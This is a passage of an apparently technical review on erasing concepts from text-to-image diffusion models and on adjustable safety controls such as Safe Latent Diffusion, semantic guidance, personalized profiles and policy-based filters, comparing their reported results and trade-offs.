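| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 sexual terms | 50.6% | 65.0% |

Erasing ten celebrities made MACE worse at drawing unrelated objects. SuPLoRA slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Its developers say it may work less well when the erased concepts have no common parent, and it's hard to think of a useful parent for "blood", "suicide" and "hate".

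Smaller tests look more encouraging. TICoE, the picture-based method from Li and colleagues, erased churches, Van Gogh and cats one after another with only mild damage to other images, but the test covered only these three unrelated concepts. *Mosaic* (2026) criticises earlier tests of multiple erasure for checking each concept in a separate image, and introduces a benchmark that puts several unwanted concepts in one scene.

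### Content that is inappropriate only in combination

Some images are inappropriate although nothing in them is inappropriate by itself. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, use the example of children drinking wine. Most people want a model that can draw each separately, so erasing single concepts works badly. Erasing "wine" spoils pictures of restaurants, erasing "kids" spoils far more, and erasing neither leaves the model able to draw underage drinking.

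A longer list doesn't help, because erasing a list blocks an image that contains any concept on it, while the definition requires the concepts to appear together. Listing the combinations is impractical without a way to find the relevant ones. A thousand harmless concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and Nie's team point out that nobody has an established list of the risky combinations.

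Their method, CoGFD, starts from a theme. One language model proposes combinations that express it, such as "boys drink beer", and a second checks the proposals. Fine-tuning then changes the model's response to each combination while preserving its response to the parts:

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

$D$ measures how far the edited model's noise predictions have moved from the original's in the early denoising steps, which determine a picture's main contents. $m$ is the combination and the $c_i$ are its parts. With α = 0.5, the loss starts at 1. An edit that moves the combination by 2 and leaves the parts unchanged lowers it to 0.57. If the edit also moves "kids" and "wine" by 0.5 each, the loss rises to 1.43, so training avoids such an edit.

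Nie and colleagues built a test set of ten inappropriate themes with 100 concept combinations each. They report that CoGFD beat earlier methods, including ESD and UCE, at erasing the combinations and preserving the individual concepts in them. This is probably the most promising answer to this part of the coverage problem. But someone still has to think of each theme, and a health campaign against underage drinking may need the kind of picture that CoGFD erases.

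### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, studied how erasing a concept affects related concepts. They described 79 everyday objects in 64 ways each, with or without a size, a colour and a material, as in "a small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056 prompts. Erasing "car" should remove every kind of car, while erasing "red car" should not affect red buses.

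The researchers generated four images per prompt with each of six methods, and had CLIP and three question-answering models check the results. They also tested prompts with two objects, such as "a wooden bench and a bird", to see whether erasing the bench would produce a wooden bird. These are the CLIP results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Erased concept still drawn | Other concepts drawn | Attribute moved to the other object |
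|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back. With each of the six methods, the model lost at least a quarter of what it could draw before, and still produced the erased concept in about a quarter to a third of images. The damage was worst for concepts similar to the erased one. In one example, models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair.

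These losses are far larger than those in the MACE paper, where 97% of other objects survived. That test used plain prompts for ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. Saha's prompts include concepts closely related to the erased one, where interference is more likely. Some also describe strange things, like a metallic pizza, so the average loss probably overstates the damage in everyday use.

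Erasing a broad category hardly worked. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced them in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. Erasure worked best for "indoor", where the figure was still 57% to 62%. A developer who erases "violence" might find that the model still draws stabbings. Tu's experiments with celebrities show the opposite problem, that erasing the members of a category individually damages the category itself.

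Saha and colleagues found that erasing all the variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one at a time removed the object more reliably than erasing them all at once. They compared only the effect on the erased object, though, and repeated edits may do more damage to other images.

### Damage to ordinary scenes

Erasing one concept thoroughly can also harm unrelated pictures. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts like "a green banana and a brown dog". They used two composition benchmarks to check whether the model gave each object the right colour, number and position. They also rewrote 200 I2P prompts to remove the nudity, changing "a naked man" to "a man", and measured how well the pictures matched the new prompts.

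| Method | Nudity removed | Change in composition score | Change on rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | – | – | 17.9 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.3 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5.1% | −12.1% | 17.8 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.8 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.0 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% | 23.0 |
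| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.1 |

SalUn and EraseDiff removed all the nudity, but also much of the model's ability to draw anything else. SalUn often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. Any nudity test would count these images as successes, which makes SalUn's good score in the comparison of 13 methods less impressive.

ACE is an important exception to the consistent trade-off between erasure and composition that Komaei Koma and colleagues describe. It removed nearly all the nudity without changing the average composition score. However, it did worse on the rewritten prompts, and its score for placing objects correctly relative to one another fell by 31%. UCE also kept its average composition score, but the share of two-object prompts it drew correctly fell from 35% to 27%.

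FID does not detect most of this damage. ESD's FID was almost the same as the unedited model's, but editing reduced the success rate on two-object prompts from 35% to 24%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already poor at such prompts. Newer models may have more ability to lose, or they may withstand the edits better.

### Methods that protect other concepts

Papers on newer methods often claim to erase a concept without harming others, but what this means depends on how they measure harm. MACE and SuPLoRA measure how often a classifier recognises celebrities or objects that were not meant to be erased, and both also report FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions.

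Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, instead use FID to compare pictures of the surviving concepts before and after the intervention. Their method, CARE, subtracts the unwanted concept from the values in the cross-attention layers during generation. The difficulty is that the direction for "Snoopy" includes features that other cartoon characters share. CARE corrects the direction $t$ with a set of concepts to protect, the rows of $B$:

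$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

$M$ is the number of protected concepts, and γ sets the balance between erasing and protecting. Suppose two numbers describe each concept, the first representing a general cartoon look and the second something peculiar to Snoopy. If $t$ is (1, 1), the only protected concept is (2, 0) and γ is 0.5, then $d$ is about (0.22, 2). Subtracting along $d$ removes mostly the part peculiar to Snoopy.

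When Snoopy was erased, CARE protected pictures of Mickey Mouse better than SPM or MACE did, with an FID of 4.4 against 33.1 and 118.0. But when both characters were erased, CARE removed Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD, the method it builds on. CARE lowered Mickey's CLIP score from 26.6 to 22.6, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.9. CARE also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with the code can turn it off.

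How well a protective method appears to work depends on the measurement. EAP, another such method, looks for the concepts that an edit would damage most and tries to preserve them. In an independent comparison by Komaei Koma's team, it had the best FID, 17.5, slightly better than the unedited model's. However, its composition score fell by 6.7%, and its success rate on two-object prompts fell from 35% to 26%.

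### What broader erasure does to a narrower definition

Broader erasure partly solves the coverage problem. It works best for content with a recognisable appearance, and erasing RECE's eleven terms removed about three quarters of the flagged images. It works poorly for broad categories, and combinations need a different kind of method. Removing the last part of a concept can also damage other images. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) compares two strengths of the same method on nudity. The weaker one cut the number of exposed body parts from 1,234 to 224. The stronger one cut it to 180, but FID worsened from 27.3 to 29.6.

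Every addition to the list makes over-blocking worse for people with a narrower definition. They lose the added concepts and also some quality in pictures that nobody objects to. In Tu's experiments, a model with only ten objects erased still drew 93% of the other objects recognisably. A customer who wanted only those ten erased, but had to share the model with 64 concepts erased, would get about 65% and lose the celebrities too.

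Erasing a concept interferes most with similar concepts, so it most affects people whose work is close to the erased content. Artistic nudity is similar to sexual nudity, so an art school may lose the ability to generate some life drawings even if the developer meant to erase only pornography. Adding life drawing to the list of protected concepts might help the school, but not customers who want all nudity blocked.

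## Leaving the definition to the user or the application

One fixed rule cannot satisfy people who disagree about the same picture, but a rule that varies with the user might. The model then needs an input besides the prompt, such as a list of things to avoid, a strength setting, a profile of the user or a written policy. It must also still be able to draw disputed content, because some users want it. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes one such method and notes that a new target generally requires another edit to the weights, while a control that acts during generation can switch targets without one.

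### Steering away from a written list

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise prediction to the two that ordinary guidance uses. At each step the model predicts the noise for an empty prompt, for the user's prompt and for a written safety description, which by default is the 20-term phrase beginning "hate, harassment, violence". The program combines all three:

$$\text{guided} = \text{unconditional} + \alpha \times (\text{conditional} - \text{unconditional} - \text{correction})$$

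$$\text{correction} = m \times (\text{safety} - \text{unconditional})$$

The program works out the multiplier $m$ separately for each number in the latent. It first subtracts the safety prediction from the conditional one. If the result is at or above a threshold λ, $m$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise $m$ is the size of the gap times a large constant, capped at 1. (The formula in the paper takes the larger of that value and 1, but Schramowski and colleagues describe a cap in the text.)

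In the running example, the unconditional prediction is 0.20, the conditional prediction is 0.50 and α is 7.5. Suppose the safety prediction is 0.60 and the threshold λ is 0.01. The difference, 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, is below the threshold, so $m$ is 1 and the correction is 0.40. The guided prediction becomes 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.55, where ordinary guidance would give 2.45. If the safety prediction is 0.30 instead, the difference is 0.20, which is above the threshold, so the guided prediction stays at 2.45.

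*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) interprets the threshold as a test of whether the prompt is too close to the unwanted concept. The test is cruder than that because it uses a signed difference, not a distance. Safety predictions of 0.60 and 0.40 are equally far from 0.50, but only 0.60 triggers a correction.

Two further settings control when and how strongly the correction acts. A warm-up period leaves the first few steps alone so that the picture's layout can form. Momentum strengthens a correction that keeps pointing in the same direction from step to step. Schramowski's team combined these settings into four strengths:

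| Setting | Steps before correction starts | Threshold λ | Images flagged on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

FID worsens at every step. In a user study, however, 62% to 64% of participants judged the corrected images to be as good as the originals or better. The paper interprets this as a slight preference for the corrected images, but the percentages include ties, so participants may not have noticed much difference.

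At the maximum setting, almost every position falls below the threshold and $m$ is nearly always 1. Leaving momentum aside, the formula reduces to

$$\text{guided} = \text{unconditional} + \alpha \times (\text{conditional} - \text{safety})$$

A negative prompt gives the same expression with "safety" in place of the first term. This explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that the maximum setting often behaves like a negative prompt. The maximum setting still left half as many flagged images as the negative prompt (9% against 18%), perhaps because momentum at this setting can double a persistent correction.

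### What a strength setting can adjust

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It may also leave nudity in an oil painting, where the stronger settings add clothes. An artist and a parent can therefore use the same model weights at different settings.

A strength setting works well for people who differ only in how strict they are. But no point on a single scale suits both Americans, who ranked violence as more severe than sexual content in the eight-country survey, and Egyptians, who did the reverse. The setting also affects some categories more than others, as the weak setting cut flagged images by 34% in I2P's sexual category but only 16% in the violence category.

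Users with different priorities need to change the description itself. A history teacher could delete "blood" and "weapons" from the 20 terms and keep "nudity". Schramowski's team say such changes are easy, but they used one description for all their I2P results, so they didn't measure how cleanly deleting a term restores the images it suppressed. The terms probably overlap, as "violence" and "blood" did in the negative-prompt test by Chen and colleagues, so the teacher might have to delete several to get one kind of picture back.

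The method also relies on what the model has learned about each term, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data. Their results give this advice limited support, because combining Safe Latent Diffusion with the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced less inappropriate content than either measure alone. They also warn that reversing the sign of the correction would make the model generate mainly inappropriate images, and that a company could use the method for censorship. They urge anyone who deploys it to publish what it suppresses.

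### Eleven models, one description

Brack and colleagues tested instructions of this kind on a larger scale in the paper where they criticise erasure. They compared negative prompts with semantic guidance, a general image-editing method that, like Safe Latent Diffusion, adds a term to the guidance formula and is designed to keep other changes small. They ran 11 models on I2P with each method and without either, generating over 1.5 million images. The table gives the percentage of images flagged for seven of the models.

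| Model | No instruction | Negative prompt | Semantic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38 | 16 | 12 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 36 | 14 | 11 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35 | 13 | 9 |
| MultiFusion | 31 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 38 | 19 | 15 |
| Cutesexyrobutts (tuned for sexualised images) | 51 | 29 | 17 |
| Paella | 55 | 40 | 27 |

Both methods reduced the number of flagged images on all 11 models. MultiFusion had the best results, although it uses the same image generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its text encoder is more capable, and Brack's team suggest that a model needs to represent the safety description well to avoid what it describes.

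Filtering the training data had a much smaller effect. In I2P's sexual category, detectors flagged 29% of images from the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% from version 2.0 and 22% from version 2.1. Semantic guidance lowered the figure for version 1.4 to 5%. Brack and colleagues conclude that instructions are more promising than filtering alone, and that training on inappropriate images helps a model avoid generating them.

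The second conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Version 2.0 was trained on filtered data and responded to instructions just as well as version 1.4 did. But the filter let through a good deal of inappropriate material, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on thoroughly filtered data would respond.

Instructions also worked less well on some prompts. Even with semantic guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an average of 12% of images were flagged, and the worst prompt in a random batch of 25 would be expected to give 69% flagged images. The operator of a children's app could not rely on the average, because a child might type that prompt.

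Brack's team used only one description, the 20-term phrase, so they tested how well instructions suppress unwanted content, but not how well instructions adapt to different definitions. Testing adaptability would require at least two descriptions and a check that each one removed the content it listed and nothing else.

### Later controls during generation

Newer methods mostly try to suppress as much inappropriate content as earlier ones while changing less of the image. *SP-Guard* (2025) reports about the same safety as Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting, with much smaller changes to the images.

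*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) adds an adjustable control to Flux. The method uses classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect attention patterns that tend to produce nudity, and shifts attention away from them at each step. One hard test used FLUX.1-dev with a LoRA that makes it draw explicit content. NudeNet found nudity in 56.3% of the I2P images without the control, and in 53.3%, 45.5% and 39.6% at the light, moderate and strong settings. In the same test, ESD raised the rate to 59.4% and UCE lowered it only to 53.8%.

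Two images in five is still a lot for the strictest setting, but a question-answering model flagged only 1.7% of the same images, down from 8.1%. The measured amount of remaining nudity therefore depends heavily on the detector. Changing the target is harder than editing a sentence, because each new kind of content needs its own classifier. Azam and colleagues call their method a way of enforcing a policy and leave the definition of safety to whoever deploys it.

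Other methods change the prompt before generation. *SPOT* (2026) has a language model rewrite risky prompts and leave the others alone, and a second model then checks the finished picture. *DiSCO* (2026) searches for a rewrite by comparing candidates with reference examples. An extension of the method sorts the examples into several levels of safety and gives each level a weight:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{levels}} \text{weight} \times \text{average similarity to that level's examples}$$

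Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to the safe, borderline and explicit levels, and another has 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. An art school that weights the levels 1, 0 and −1 gets scores of 0.5 and 0.4, so it keeps the first candidate. A children's app that also gives the borderline level a weight of −1 gets 0 and 0.3, so it keeps the second. The same search can therefore serve both customers. People disagree about which levels and weights to use, and *DiSCO* leaves choosing them for a particular audience or jurisdiction to future work.

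### A profile for each user

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train a model to respond to a description of the user. To get examples of people with different limits, they simulated 1,000 users. They sampled each user's age, gender, religion and health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer what such a person would ban or allow.

Their dataset, Sage, covers ten categories of content. Seven depend on the user: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. The other three are illegal activity, intellectual property infringement and political content. Lei's team want to suppress these three for everybody and leave them out of the personalised training.

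Sage contains 44,100 pairs of images, each showing an unsafe and a safe version of the same scene. A language model wrote the two prompts for each harmful concept, and FLUX.1-dev generated the images. Training treats the safe image as the preferred one if the user bans the concept, and the unsafe image as the preferred one if the user allows the concept and the prompt includes it.

A single adapter, shared by all users, passes each user's limits to the image model. A language model turns a one- or two-sentence summary of the user's profile into 4,096 numbers (16 KB). New cross-attention layers turn these numbers into keys and values, and add their output to that of the ordinary text layers. The original weights stay frozen, and generation takes about 6% longer.

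Training compares the adapted model with a frozen copy on both images of a pair. Call the adapted model's error in predicting noise $\ell$ and the frozen copy's error $\ell_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\Delta = (\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})_{\text{preferred}} - (\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})_{\text{rejected}}$$

$$L = -\log \sigma(-k\Delta)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $k$ sets how sharply the loss responds to Δ. A negative Δ means the adapted model has become better at the preferred image relative to the rejected one. At the start Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the error on the safe image then falls by 0.02 and the error on the unsafe one rises by 0.03. For a user who bans the content, Δ is −0.05, and with $k$ = 20 the loss falls to 0.31. For a user who allows it, the preference is reversed, so Δ is 0.05 and the loss rises to 1.31. The model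 can do well for both users only if the image it generates depends on the user's profile.

Lei and colleagues compared five profiles, from the most permissive (1) to the strictest (5), with methods that treat all users alike. One such method, SafetyDPO, trains on similar pairs, but the safe image is always the preferred one. The table gives the inappropriate probability on Sage.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
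|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.505 | 0.580 |
| ESD-u | 0.516 | 0.575 |
| UCE | 0.504 | 0.588 |
| SafetyDPO | 0.430 | 0.465 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 0.311 | – |
| Profile 1 | 0.256 | 0.390 |
| Profile 2 | 0.223 | 0.329 |
| Profile 3 | 0.215 | 0.291 |
| Profile 4 | 0.200 | 0.158 |
| Profile 5 | 0.203 | 0.096 |

ESD appears to have no effect. According to the appendix, Lei's team retrained ESD to erase all seven adjustable categories, so a narrow target can't be the reason. The same model also barely improved on I2P, where the rate fell from 0.380 to 0.356, while Gandikota's team had halved the average with a 20-term phrase. The seven category names may be poor targets, or the settings may have been wrong. Either way, this result is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned erasure would do.

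### Whether the profiles give users what they want

On SDXL, the strictest profile produced about a quarter as many flagged images as the most permissive one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of flagged images ranged only from 0.256 to about 0.200 across profiles, and the two strictest profiles were nearly equal.

Permissive profiles are a bigger problem. Profile 1 describes a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content. With his profile, both models produce fewer flagged images than with any of the fixed methods, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces about half as many as it does unmodified. The model evidently withholds much of what this user allows, perhaps partly because training always favors the safe image when the prompt is safe, whoever the user is. Lei and colleagues nevertheless write that this profile relaxes over-cautious constraints, and people might like its pictures,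 which had the best scores for visual quality.

Lei's team also measured a pass rate, because a count of flagged images doesn't show whether each user got the right images. An image passes if it shows nothing the user bans and includes any allowed content requested in the prompt. On SDXL, 68% of images passed, compared with 19% for the unmodified model. The rate was 65% for simulated users not included in the training data.

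The best alternative combined SafetyDPO with a language model that rewrote each prompt to fit the profile, and 57% of its images passed. Such rewriting tended to remove disputed content even for users who allowed it. Adding the profile to the end of the prompt made the person in the picture start to resemble the person in the profile. A children's app that adds "for a 5-year-old user" to every prompt may therefore get more pictures of five-year-olds.

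GPT-4.1-mini inferred the users' limits, wrote the prompts and judged whether the images passed. It agreed with human experts on 84% of 120 test cases, which is good evidence that it can apply a given list. Other experts checked that the unsafe images showed the intended harm and that the rewritten prompts removed it. But nobody asked real people with these backgrounds what they would ban, so the 68% measures how well the image model follows the limits that GPT-4.1-mini inferred for 1,000 users.

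The user profiles include some stereotypes. The profile that bans self-harm and sexuality describes a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression, and the strict fourth profile describes a 19-year-old Buddhist man with impaired vision. In the DIVE ratings, people of the same ethnicity and generation still disagreed about most borderline pictures, so a system that guessed users' limits from demographics would often be wrong.

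Lei's team trained separate versions to see which information helped. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pass rate was 38% with demographics alone, 51% with only the lists of banned and allowed categories, and 64% with both. The lists matter more. The extra 13 points from demographics may not carry over to real users, because the simulated limits were themselves based on demographics. Lei's team recommends that real systems let users state their limits instead of inferring them.

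That recommendation doesn't work for the fifth profile, a five-year-old girl with an intellectual disability. Somebody else has to choose her settings, presumably a parent or a school, who may disagree with each other. A 15-year-old may want pictures for a project on self-harm that a parent would block. The system also cannot verify a person's claim to be 35. "The user" in these papers can mean the person who types the prompt, the person who sees the picture or the person who controls the account, and their interests differ.

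### Erasers and filters that change with each request

*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) is a step towards erasure on demand. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to produce a LoRA from the CLIP embedding of the prompt. For a prompt about an erased concept, the LoRA steers the image towards a harmless substitute. For other prompts, the LoRA's weights are close to zero, so the model behaves as before.

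The hypernetwork also takes a step number as input, and training makes the difference between its outputs at two consecutive steps match one update of ordinary erasure training. It thus learns the sequence of updates that produces a finished LoRA, without requiring a LoRA to be trained for every concept first as an example.

A single hypernetwork erased 100 celebrities at once. A detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 0.5% of images, and it recognised 100 celebrities who had not been erased in 86%. Both results were slightly better than MACE's. On FLUX.1-dev, the method reduced the number of exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts from 605 to 32, while ESD left 506.

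This greatly reduces interference, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between users. The LoRA depends on the prompt, so a child and an art student who type the same prompt get the same LoRA. The list of forbidden concepts is also set during training. In principle, a hypernetwork could also take the user's list as input, but Wójcik and colleagues didn't build one that does.

Some filters already take the definition as an input. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) treats an image's acceptability as dependent on the policy in force, and introduces a test with 28 policies based on seven kinds of risk and five moderation scenarios. Most earlier tests gave each image a single label, so they couldn't measure whether a filter changes its verdict when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a model to judge an image against a written policy. In one example, under a policy that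 allows sexual content, a sexual image passes and the other unsafe images are blocked.

These filters handle conflicting definitions well because one model can apply the art school's policy to one request and the children's app's policy to the next. However, they check only finished pictures, so a blocked request wastes computation and leaves the user with nothing. Brack's team had already raised both objections to output filters in 2023.

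A filter also has to recognise what a policy describes. Jang and colleagues found that deployed moderation systems miss harm that depends on local knowledge, especially in political, hateful and religious images. A user can ban "hate" and still see a hateful symbol that the filter misclassifies as decoration. The adapter from Lei's team has a similar weakness. Its strictest profile on SDXL produced 35% unsafe images on 21 harmful concepts missing from its training data, such as a burning cross and a yellow star badge, compared with 12% on concepts it was trained on.

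### A shared minimum with adjustable limits above it

If users could set every limit themselves, they could also allow content that hardly anyone defends. Lei and colleagues therefore propose a "Universal Safety Floor", a set of prohibitions that no user can lift. They give a ban on sexual imagery of children as an example. Personal settings would apply to everything else.

*Palette* (2026), a paper on language models, formalizes personal limits. Let $R_G$ be the requests that general rules permit and $R_U$ those legitimate for a particular user. The system should answer everything in $R_U$, including requests outside $R_G$ that the user's profession justifies. It should refuse everything else, including requests in $R_G$ that this user doesn't want. The paper defines universal harms as requests outside both sets.

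Under that definition, a harm stops being universal for anyone whose $R_U$ includes it, so somebody has to check what goes into $R_U$. A real floor needs a third set, $F$, which the user can't change:

$$\text{permitted} = R_U \setminus F$$

The symbol ∖ means "except for". In the earlier example of three customers, $F$ would contain only sexual nudity, which all three want to block, and each customer's own settings would cover artistic nudity, war injuries and drug use. If the controls worked perfectly, the minimum number of errors would fall from 3 with a single fixed model to 0.

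The benefit depends on keeping $F$ small. Sage's three fixed categories are much broader than sexual imagery of children. They include political content, which only one of the five companies in the 2024 comparison of published rules prohibited, and illegal activity, which may appear in an ordinary scene from a crime novel. Every disputed item in $F$ brings back the original conflict for the people who want such images. Sage's adjustable "sexuality" category would also need to block sexual imagery of children whatever the user's settings.

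Developers can erase the minimum set of prohibited concepts from the model and use written descriptions, profiles or filters for the disputed content. Black Forest Labs divides the techniques similarly for FLUX.2.

Commercial services already combine fixed and adjustable limits in a simple form. When OpenAI offered its gpt-image-1 model to developers, it kept the safeguards against harmful images from ChatGPT and added a moderation setting with two values, "auto" and the less restrictive "low". OpenAI shut that model down in October 2026, but its current developer reference still lists only those two values for its image models. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* describes a finer scale for the company's hosted service, from 0 (strictest) to 5, with 2 as the default.

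Both settings control how strict the moderation is overall but not by category, so neither suits a customer who wants strict moderation of nudity and looser moderation of war injuries. An application's developer chooses the setting for each request, and the application's users may never learn what it is. A developer who wants stricter rules can add a filter, but one who needs images that the service blocks even at its loosest setting has to find another model.
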